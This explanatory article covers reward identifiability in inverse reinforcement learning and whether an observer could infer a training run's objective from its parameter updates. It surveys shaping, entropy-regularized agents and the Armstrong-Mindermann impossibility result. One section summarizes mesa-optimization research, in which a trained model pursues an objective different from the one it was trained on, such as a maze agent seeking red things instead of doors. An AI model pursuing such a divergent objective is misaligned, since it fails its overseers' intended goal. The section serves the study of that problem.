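# Reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning and the objective of a training process

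## The question and the terms it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer the reward that the agent pursues. The agent is usually a person, an animal or a robot, but one can also apply IRL to the training of a neural network. Training repeatedly changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Could an observer who saw only those changes infer the objective of the training process?

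A training process has no intentions, so the question is whether the observer could work out which function the process raises or lowers, and how much the answer would depend on what the observer assumed about the procedure. IRL has theorems on the same question for agents, but no single work settles whether the limits in those theorems also apply to training.

### Agents, rewards and policies

IRL inverts the problem of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. A *state* is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment, and an *action* is a move the agent can make in that state. The action leads to a next state, either with certainty or with some probability. A state, an action and the next state make up a *transition*, and a *reward function* R assigns a number to every transition. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its introductory course on reinforcement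 learning, describes the agent's goal as maximizing cumulative reward, or *return*. In the version that matters most for IRL, a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward according to how long the agent waits for it, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount keeps an endless sum finite and reflects the ordinary preference for cash now over cash later.

A *policy* gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. A policy's *value function* gives the expected return from starting in each state and following the policy. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible expected return from every state, and there may be several. The states, actions, transition probabilities, starting point, reward and discount factor together form a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

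Suppose a robot is in a corridor with three cells, A, B and C, and C holds a charger. It can step left or right, and a step into the wall leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 on reaching the charger, where the walk ends. With γ = 0.9, under the optimal policy, "always step right", the value of B is 1 and the value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A robot that starts in A and bumps into the wall twice before stepping right receives a discounted reward of 0.9³, about 0.73.

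### From behaviour back to reward

IRL starts from the policy and looks for R. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. Part of its appeal is practical, because for many tasks nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes what may be the largest application so far, a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on the model improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

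In an application like that one, it may not matter much whether the inferred reward is what motivated the travellers, so long as the routes are good. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes this use of IRL, as an aid to imitation, from its use for understanding an agent's preferences, where the inferred reward has to be faithful to the true one. The question about training processes falls under the second, much more demanding use.

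The same difficulty arises in daily life. A woman who cycles to work every morning may like the exercise, or she may not want to pay the bus fare. She would cycle on every ordinary day with either motive, so observing more of those days can't show which one she has, though a week of free buses might. The inference also depends on what she believes. If she wrongly thinks that no bus goes near her office, her cycling is poor evidence of either motive.

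The IRL literature calls that assumption a *behavioural model*. It maps a reward function to the policy that an agent with this reward would follow. In the simplest behavioural model, the agent follows an optimal policy. In others, the agent makes errors but takes better actions more often than worse ones. Skalse and Abate stress that the relation between human preferences and behaviour is far too complicated for any such formula, so in practice the model is always somewhat wrong.

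Identifiability has an exact meaning once the behavioural model is fixed. Let f be the model, so that f(R) is the policy that goes with reward R. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of behaviour can distinguish R₁ from R₂. Rewards that give the same policy form a class, and unlimited data identifies only the class that contains the true reward. The reward is *identifiable* if that class has one member and *identifiable up to a class* otherwise. For example, potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to a reward for some function Φ of states, never changes which policies are optimal. The classes depend on f, so changing the behavioural model changes what the same behaviour can establish.

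Rawat and Rust, whose survey connects IRL to an older literature in economics, treat identifiability as a question about inverting a map. The map takes the reward, the agent's beliefs about transitions and its discount factor to a policy, and the question is whether only one such combination produces a given policy. On this view the reward is one of several unknowns, and each additional unknown makes more candidates consistent with the policy.

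Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. If the robot in the corridor received no reward at the charger but −1 for every step it took before the walk ended, stepping right would still be optimal. An observer who sees an optimal policy therefore can't tell this reward from the original, and either would work for programming a second robot to walk the same corridor. But the two rewards lead to different behavior if the wall to the left of A is replaced with a trapdoor that ends the walk. Under the per-step reward, a robot in A gets a return of −1 for stepping into the trapdoor and −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 for walking to the charger, so it should take the trapdoor, while a robot rewarded for reaching the charger should still step right.

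### Parameters, losses and updates

A neural network's parameters form one long list of numbers, w. A *loss* L(w) gives each setting of the parameters a single score, such as the average error on a set of examples, with lower scores better. The *gradient* ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, if one measures distance in the ordinary way. *Gradient descent* takes a small step in the opposite direction and repeats:

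wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

The *learning rate* η scales the step. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats this step as common to all the standard deep learning methods, whatever refinements they add.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and the loss L(w) = ½(w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −3, so with η = 0.1 the parameter moves to 0.3. The slope there is −2.7, so the parameter moves next to 0.57. The observer in the opening question sees the sequence 0, 0.3, 0.57, … and has to infer L from it.

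The *training process* is the procedure that changes the parameters, and the trained model is its result. Its *update rule* maps the current parameters to the next change in them; some rules also use stored quantities, such as a running average of past gradients. An *objective* is a reward or a loss. An *optimizer* maps an objective to an update rule. For example, gradient descent with η = 0.1 maps the loss ½(w − 3)² to the rule "add 0.1 × (3 − w) to w". An optimizer is the counterpart of a behavioural model, which maps a reward to a policy.

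### Three objectives that are easy to confuse

"The objective" of a training run can mean three things. It can mean the loss in the code, which a programmer wrote and anyone with access can read. It can mean the objective that explains the updates, which is the function that, combined with some plausible optimizer, reproduces the changes in the parameters. Or it can mean the objective of the trained model, which is whatever the model pursues when it acts, if it pursues anything.

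*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines how a trained model's objective can differ from the objective used to train it. In the paper's terms, the *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects among models. If a trained model itself searches over plans or outputs, the criterion it uses in that search is its *mesa-objective*. In the paper's example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and the base objective rewards reaching a door. An agent that pursues red things will score just as well in training, but will pursue the wrong object once the doors are blue and something else is red. Many models have no mesa-objective. An image classifier, for example, is good at its task because of training and generally does no search of its own.

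Hubinger and colleagues also define a model's *behavioral objective*, the objective that the model's behaviour appears to optimize. More precisely, it is the objective that perfect IRL would recover, an idea they credit to Jan Leike and colleagues. The link between IRL and the objectives of machine learning systems is therefore not new, but they apply IRL to the trained model. Here, the observed behaviour is the sequence of updates made by the training process.

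Under their treatment, any system has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap: score 1 for doing what the system in fact does, and 0 for anything else. The bottle cap satisfies this objective perfectly, and we learn nothing from that. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches for what scores well on an explicit objective. Whether it does so depends on its internal structure, which its input and output do not settle. They count learning algorithms as optimizers, which they can do because they know how the algorithms work. An observer who sees only a training process's updates lacks that knowledge, and could always explain them with the empty objective "make exactly these updates".

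### Why reading the code does not settle the question

The code usually contains a function named loss, but it is still an open question whether this loss alone explains the updates.

The quantity that a program calls its "loss" is sometimes plainly not the objective of training. In policy gradient methods, a common family in reinforcement learning, the programmer computes a "loss" by multiplying the log-probability of each action by the return that followed, averaging, and flipping the sign. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, warns students not to read this number as a measure of performance. At the current parameters, and on data that the current policy has just produced, the gradient of the loss is the negative of the gradient of expected return, which is all the method requires. After one update, this no longer holds. Further updates on the same batch could drive the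 loss towards minus infinity, and OpenAI says that the policy would usually get worse. Expected return, which the "loss" does not compute, is a much better candidate for the objective behind these updates.

Even in what should be the easy case, plain gradient descent on an ordinary loss, the path as a whole is not what one would expect from simple descent, although each step is −η∇L by construction. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a one-parameter loss of curvature S, L(x) = ½Sx². A step of gradient descent turns x into (1 − ηS)x, so if S is greater than 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. In real networks the *sharpness*, the largest curvature in any direction, tends to climb during training until it reaches this threshold. When Cohen and colleagues trained a small image model with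 η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200, the sharpness reached it at around step 2,900. The parameters began to swing back and forth, and the loss went up. Then the sharpness dropped back below the threshold and the swings died down. Similar episodes recurred for the rest of training.

Averaged over the swings, the parameters follow a smooth path that Cohen and colleagues call the central flow. When there is a single sharp direction, it obeys

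dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where S(w) is the sharpness and σ² the squared size of the swings. The first term is descent on the loss. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, call the second a "sharpness-reduction force", and it pushes the parameters towards flatter regions. They describe the whole as descent on the loss within the region where sharpness is at most 2/η, so the learning rate, which appears nowhere in the loss, decides where the path may go. They also derive central flows for Adam, a widely used optimizer, and for other methods with momentum.

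This does not show that the loss in the code is the wrong one. Cohen and colleagues found that the loss falls steadily along the central flow, even while the raw loss jumps about. An observer who saw every step and knew the update rule would see nothing inconsistent with L. But an observer who saw only the smoothed path and took it for plain descent would infer something other than L. It is also hard to say exactly what they would infer. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020), an earlier paper, concluded that gradient descent in effect lowers a modified loss, with an added penalty on large gradients that grows with the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues report that this correction helps slightly while training is stable but fails once the swings begin, when most of the discrepancy arises. Their own theory covers training on the full data set at every step. Training on random batches,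 the usual practice, shows similar behaviour but still lacks a theory of this kind.

The gap is widest where the stated reward contains no information. Developers often train language models on mathematics problems with a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a coin flip replaces the checker. The expected reward is then one half whatever the model answers, so no change to the parameters can raise it. The paper shows that training still moves the parameters in a consistent direction. The training algorithm uses *clipping*, which limits how far an update may move the probability of a word or word fragment from its old value. Under random rewards, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied and more confident.

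Researchers dispute whether such training also improves the answers. One group reported striking gains for a family of models called Qwen-Math, a second suspected that those models had already been exposed to the test problems, and a third found no consistent benefit and sometimes harm. Chen and colleagues find gains in other model families too, and argue that neither clipping nor the added confidence accounts for them. Because the updates make the model more confident, an observer who assumed that they increased a reward might well infer a reward for confidence, even though nobody wrote one. Whether to call confidence the objective of the process or a side effect of the optimizer depends on where one draws the line between the two, which the updates alone do not determine.

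## What behaviour reveals about a reward when the agent's rationality is known

Even an observer who knows an agent's behavioural model, its whole policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor can only narrow the reward to a class of rewards that would produce the same policy. The size of that class depends mainly on whether the agent always takes the best action or sometimes errs, because errors give information about the reward.

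### Rewards that make a policy optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell considered an agent that makes no errors and characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They let the reward depend only on the current state, so R is a list with one number per state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the same matrix for an alternative action a. The policy's value function satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

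Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition in a few lines. A policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain by switching to another action for a single step. The agent collects R(s) in state s whatever it does there, so the current reward cancels and only the expected value of the next state matters. The policy's own action must do at least as well as every alternative, P₁V ≥ PₐV, and substituting for V gives

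(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every alternative a, in every state.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy. Martin lists this among the method's problems in university slides. An agent that cares about nothing might do anything, including what the observer saw. Any constant reward satisfies the inequality for the same reason. If a reward satisfies it, so does every positive multiple of that reward, so an optimal agent's behaviour can't show how strongly it cares.

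A made-up example shows how weak the condition can be. An agent in state A or B can stay or move to the other state, and γ = 0.9. The observer sees it always move from A and always stay in B. Under this policy V(B) = R(B) + 0.9V(B), so V(B) = 10R(B), and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). In either state the policy's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so the inequality requires V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). This is all the policy reveals about the reward, which could be 1 in B and 0 in A, 1,000 in B and 0 in A, or 0 in B and −1 in A. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that an agent that goes from A to B may like B or dislike A.

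A common way to choose among these rewards is to take the one under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the observer, not the behaviour. Shehab and colleagues report that researchers have no general consensus on how to choose.

### Potential shaping

Rewards that depend on the whole transition, and not only on the state, have a further ambiguity, which researchers found through a practical problem. Developers often add rewards to help an agent learn, such as a small bonus for each step towards a goal, but a badly chosen bonus can distract the agent from the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards avoid this problem.

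Their answer was potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state after s. To see why this is safe, follow an agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted changes:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so the sum after T steps is −Φ(s₀) plus γᵀ times the potential of the state the agent has reached. With finitely many states and γ below 1, the last part shrinks to zero as T grows, so every path from s₀ gains exactly −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from a given state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The best policy and the ranking of the others stay the same.

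In the example with A and B, let the original reward be 1 for each step the agent begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A, and let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Transition | Original reward | 0.9Φ(next) − Φ(current) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 1 | −10 | −9 |

A reward for being in B has become a reward of 9 for arriving there, with nothing for staying and a penalty of 9 for leaving. The two rewards give the same optimal policy and the same loss for deviating from it, though they suggest different motives, something like enjoying a place and enjoying the arrival. Under the original reward, an agent that leaves B and comes straight back misses a reward of 1 a step later, which is discounted to 0.9. Under the new one, it receives a penalty of 9 and then, a step later, a reward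 of 9 discounted to 8.1, so it again loses 0.9.

The two rewards for the robot in the corridor are also an example of this. Multiplying the charger reward by 9, and then shaping it with a potential of 10 in the two ordinary cells and 0 at the charger, where the walk ends, turns it into the penalty of 1 for every step. An ordinary step then earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the step into the charger earns 9 − 10 = −1.

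Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that is sure to leave the optimal policies unchanged when nothing is known about the transition probabilities. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* stress that this result depends on allowing any transitions. When an observer watches one agent in one environment, many more changes to the reward may go unnoticed.

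### An agent whose errors follow a known rule

An optimal agent never takes a worse action, so an observer never learns how much worse that action is. If an agent errs in a regular way, making errors less often when they lose more reward, the observer can infer how much worse an action is from how often the agent takes it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent of this kind. Besides its reward f(s, a), it gets a bonus at each step for being unpredictable. The bonus is λ times the *entropy* of its policy in the current state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if it takes all actions equally often. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of both is *entropy-regularized*, and its policy is

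π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ]

Here V(s) is the best total the agent can expect from s, including bonuses, and Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] is what it can expect if it takes action a first. As λ gets smaller, the agent comes closer to always taking the best action.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

with v in place of V, because the observer sees π but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that v can be any function of states. For each choice of v there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function.

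The rearrangement shows that there can be at most one such reward. For the other half of the proof, we take any v, define f by the formula, and check that v is the value function for f. An entropy-regularized agent's value function satisfies V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), with the sum over actions. Under the formula, f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this for Q makes the right-hand side v(s), because the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1. The equation has only one solution, so v is the value function for f. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves this uniqueness by showing that each application of the equation multiplies the distance between any two candidates by at most γ.

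Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state.

In the example, let λ = 1 and keep the reward of 1 for each step begun in B. From either state the agent can head for A or for B, and B is worth 1 more than A. That difference comes a step later, so it is discounted to a difference of 0.9 between the two actions. The agent therefore heads for B with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9), about 71 per cent, and for A with probability 29 per cent. If the observer puts these probabilities into the formula with v(A) = 12.41 and v(B) = 13.41, it returns the true reward. With v = 0 in both states, it returns about −0.34 for heading to B and −1.24 for heading to A, whichever state the agent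 is in. Under this second reward both states are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead. It still heads for B 71 per cent of the time, because the immediate reward for doing so is 0.9 higher.

Cao and colleagues conclude more generally that the difficulty lies in separating immediate rewards from preferences over future states. They also point out that many IRL methods in effect assume a constant v, and so treat the agent as short-sighted. The reward with v = 0 is λ log π(a|s), the policy on a logarithmic scale. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that if the candidate rewards are exactly the rewards of this form, a standard method of IRL is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the data, so the inferred reward adds no information beyond the policy.

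Behaviour also doesn't reveal the source of the agent's errors. Economists have long used models of *dynamic discrete choice*, in which an agent always takes its best action, but small shocks that the observer can't see, such as a passing mood, affect which action is best. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, this model and the entropy-regularized one give the same policy for the same reward, so no record of states and actions could show whether the agent was randomizing on purpose or responding to shocks.

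### Redistributing reward over next states

Cao and colleagues' reward depends on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, the observer faces another ambiguity. Suppose the floor is slippery, and an agent that tries to move from A to B succeeds only half the time. A reward of 1 for trying has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for reaching B and 0 for slipping, so an agent that maximizes expected return will behave the same way under both.

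Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution*, where S′ is the next state. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state and action, they have the same expected value over the next state. With n states and k actions, a reward on transitions consists of n²k numbers, but only the nk averages can affect behaviour in a fixed environment, so many papers leave the next state out of the reward. Skalse and Abate keep it because the averages depend on the transition probabilities. For example, two rewards with the same averages on a slippery floor may have different averages on a dry one.

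Impossible transitions are an extreme case. They have probability zero, so their rewards can be anything. This is why the two corridor rewards stopped being equivalent once the trapdoor was installed. Before then, the robot could not step into it, so its behaviour could not be evidence about the reward for doing so. The potential at the trapdoor is 0, as it is at the charger, so the per-step version would have needed a penalty of 10 for stepping into the trapdoor to keep the two rewards equivalent, but its penalty was only 1.

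### How the classes compare

The 1999 theorem on shaping covers reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended it to all the changes that preserve them in a given environment. Skalse and Abate then worked out exactly which rewards are indistinguishable under each of the three behavioural models that most IRL algorithms use. The first is the optimal agent, and the second is the *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. The third is the *maximal causal entropy* agent, which is another name for the entropy-regularized agent.

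The two kinds of erring agent can behave differently because a Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it would make no further errors, whereas a maximal causal entropy agent takes its own future randomness into account. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. An optimal agent might well choose the route with changes, while an agent that expects to make mistakes might prefer the direct train. The entropy bonus works in roughly this way.

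| Behavioural model | What the policy reveals in each state | Rewards that give the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Which actions are best | Those that differ by an optimality-preserving transformation |
| Boltzmann-rational | How much worse each action is than the best one | Those that differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Maximal causal entropy | How much the actions differ in value, with entropy bonuses included | Those that differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution |

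The two erring agents leave exactly the same ambiguity. For the maximal causal entropy agent, this follows from Cao and colleagues' formula. If two choices of v differ by a function w of states, the two rewards differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)], which is potential shaping with Φ = −w, averaged over the next state. For the Boltzmann-rational agent, the ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their values, so an observer can calculate from the policy how far each action falls short of the best one. The expected reward for an action is that shortfall, as a negative number, plus V*(s) − γE[V*(s′)], where V* is the optimal value function. The observer knows the shortfall but is free to choose V*.

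The class for the optimal agent is the largest. An *optimality-preserving transformation* starts from any new value function ψ and allows any new reward R₂ that satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. The new value function is as free as it was for the erring agents. But here the shortfall of every other action is free too, provided it is above zero. Shaping and redistribution are the special case in which each shortfall keeps its old size.

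In the example, both actions that lead to A fall short by 0.9, but an optimal agent would behave the same way if they fell short by different amounts. With ψ = 0, for instance, the new reward could be 0 for moving to B or staying there, −0.01 for staying in A and −100 for leaving B. For an agent that starts in A, the policy "always stay" earns 0 under the original reward, and "always move" earns about 4.7 because the agent spends every second step in B. Under the new reward, they earn −0.1 and about −474. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policy but rank these two bad policies in opposite order. An erring agent would have revealed the difference, because with the new reward it would hardly ever leave B but would often linger in A.

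Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A policy from either kind of erring agent therefore determines the whole ranking, and also the scale of the reward if the observer knows β or λ. An optimal policy generally doesn't determine the ranking, except in environments with one state and two actions and in a few special cases, such as when every action is optimal in every state.

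These results also show when a zero reward could explain the behaviour. Skalse and Abate's optimal agent takes *every* optimal action with some probability. With a zero reward all actions are optimal, so the agent would sometimes leave B, and an agent that never leaves B can't have a zero reward. Ng and Russell's inequality only requires that the observed actions be among the best, so a zero reward satisfies it. Skalse and Abate show that if the agent breaks ties in some other way, its behaviour may not even determine which policies are optimal. A zero reward would make the erring agents choose at random, so it can't explain an agent that heads for B 71 per cent of the time.

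All this assumes that the observer has the right behavioural model and will use the reward in the environment where they inferred it. Under those conditions, Skalse and Abate regard the ambiguity as harmless for all three agents if the aim is to compute an optimal policy. The ambiguity still matters to an observer who wants to know whether the agent likes being in B or only likes getting there.

### Deadlines, larger state spaces and other kinds of discounting

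A deadline can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues consider an entropy-regularized agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, with a reward that stays the same and a final payoff that the observer knows. If the agent's possible paths are varied enough, its policy determines the reward up to a constant. In the example, if there is no final payoff, the agent that gets 1 for each step begun in B and the agent that likes the step towards B behave identically until the last step. On that step, the first agent has no reason to prefer either action, so it chooses at random, while the second still heads towards B 71 per cent of the time.

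The method depends on the reward staying the same. If the reward can change over time, the observer can always explain the last step as a change in the reward. For this case, Shehab and colleagues give a version of the formula in which v can be chosen separately for every state at every step, except that it must be zero at the end. They suggest preferring the reward that changes least often, and give an efficient algorithm for finding it. This preference for simplicity, like the wide margin, is an assumption that the observer adds.

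The theorems so far apply only to states that can be counted one by one, which excludes, say, the position of a robot arm. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) shows that Cao and colleagues' formula still describes all the compatible rewards when states form a continuum, except that the policies have to match only in "almost every" state. They may differ on any set of states that the agent has zero probability of visiting, and behaviour never constrains the reward on such a *null set*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results to general action spaces as well. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they also show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But they measure error using the curvature of the function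 that the algorithm minimizes. Where a change in the weights has no effect on behaviour, that function is flat and the error isn't counted, so the guarantee covers only what the data can identify.

Belomestny and colleagues also propose a standard way to pick one reward from the class, by least squares. They weight each state and action by how often the agent visits it, which gives a single reward that can be estimated from data. They describe this reward as a representative of the class, not as a way to remove the ambiguity. In the example, the compatible reward with the smallest average square differs from the true one. It assigns about 0.45 more to being in B than to being in A, and about 0.50 more to heading for B than to heading for A, whereas the true reward depends only on being in B.

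The proof for potential shaping works only because discounting is exponential, meaning that each step's discount is γ times the one before. If the agent instead gives weight d(t) to a reward t steps away, the total change from shaping contains the term Φ(sₜ)[γd(t − 1) − d(t)]. The factor in brackets is zero at every step only if the discounting is exponential. But people often seem to discount *hyperbolically*, with weights such as 1/(1 + t), which fall steeply at first and then slowly.

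In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising counts as the full −16 and the benefit is worth 15, so they go home. Because the person's preferences change between the start and the gym, it is no longer clear which policy is optimal, and Skalse and Abate therefore define three behavioural models for such agents. They find that, in general, the agent's behaviour does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, whereas for exponential discounters the optimal policy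 is the one thing that behaviour does identify under all three standard models.

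## What behaviour reveals when the agent's rationality is unknown

The theorems of the last section assume that the observer knows the agent's behavioural model, but nobody has an accurate one for humans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who has to infer this model too, in which case behaviour alone reveals nothing about the reward. They argue that a preference for simple explanations, the usual remedy when too many hypotheses fit the data, is not enough to solve the problem.

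### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann call the behavioural model a planner and write it as p. It contains all the agent's skill at getting what it wants, and all its biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of the policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows the environment and the whole of π, so it can already predict everything the agent will do, but it still has to choose among the decompositions.

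Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R there is a behavioural model p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the model that outputs π whatever the reward is. The policy therefore rules out no reward, and it rules out only the behavioural models that do not produce π under any reward.

The woman who cycles to work might hate cycling and be so bad at acting on her preferences that she does it every morning. Even watching her during a week of free buses can't rule this out, because whatever she does that week, some behavioural model would explain it as the act of someone who hates cycling. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this is worse than the familiar ambiguities in IRL. An observer can remove much of the ambiguity about an optimal agent by watching it in enough environments, but that need not work for an agent whose rationality is unknown.

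The same problem arises in a probabilistic treatment. To work out how probable a policy is under a given reward, an observer has to average over behavioural models, weighted by plausibility, and can't get those weights from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

An assistant that acts on an agent's behalf without knowing the agent's reward can do badly by that reward. The assistant's *regret* is the best possible return under the agent's true reward minus the return that the assistant's policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. They use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that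 observe a corrupted reward.

To see why, take the reward R with the widest gap G between the returns of its best and worst policies. G is then the largest possible regret. If the assistant's policy has regret x under R, it has regret G − x under −R, because reversing the sign turns the worst policy into the best. One of these regrets must be at least G/2. In the example with states A and B, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, every return lies between −10 and 10. An assistant that always heads for B has a regret of 20 if the true reward is −1 for each step towards B and 1 for each step towards A. No policy can guarantee a regret below 10.

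*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) appeared at NIPS, a machine learning conference. In the published reviews, one reviewer thought that this bound added little to the earlier theorem and regarded the argument about simplicity as the main contribution.

### Degenerate decompositions

Suppose the agent in the example always heads for B. All five of these decompositions fit:

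| Behavioural model | Reward |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: heads for B whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for heading for B, 0 for heading for A |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for heading for B, 0 for heading for A |
| Rational: maximizes the discounted return | 1 for each step begun in B |
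| Anti-rational: minimizes the discounted return | −1 for each step begun in B |

The first three decompositions are degenerate because one half of each pair restates the policy: the behavioural model in the indifferent case, and the reward in the greedy and anti-greedy cases. The greedy agent's reward is empty in the same way as the bottle cap's objective.

These decompositions also give no useful information about the agent's mistakes. With the zero reward, no action is a mistake. The greedy agent always acts optimally for its reward, and the anti-greedy agent takes the worst possible action at every step.

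The anti-rational decomposition contains as much planning as the rational one, and its reward is the same but with the opposite sign. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the model that maps any reward R to the policy p gives for −R. The pair (−p, −R) therefore gives the same policy as (p, R), since the two minus signs cancel. An assistant that accepted the anti-rational decomposition and tried to help would keep the agent out of B.

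### Why simplicity may not help

Unsurprisingly, an observer learns nothing without making assumptions. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, but scientists still choose among them, partly by preferring simple ones. If the degenerate decompositions are contrived, the same preference might rule them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They start from the fact that no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy itself. Any program that outputs a behavioural model and a reward becomes a program for the policy once it has a short extra instruction to apply the model to the reward.

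Turning a program for the policy into a degenerate decomposition is just as easy. For the greedy decomposition, one line defines a reward of 1 if the action matches the policy's and 0 otherwise, and a short loop picks the action with the highest reward. For the indifferent one, the program adds only a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore it. The degenerate decompositions are therefore within a few instructions of the shortest possible decomposition. Reversing the signs in a sensible decomposition also takes only a few instructions, so a reward and its opposite have nearly the same complexity.

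The number of instructions this takes depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true decomposition of some person's behaviour and everything else takes millions of characters. In that language, a preference for simplicity would select the true decomposition. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which none of these conversions lengthens a program by more than some small constant c. Ordinary languages appear to qualify, but what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. An object's complexity differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

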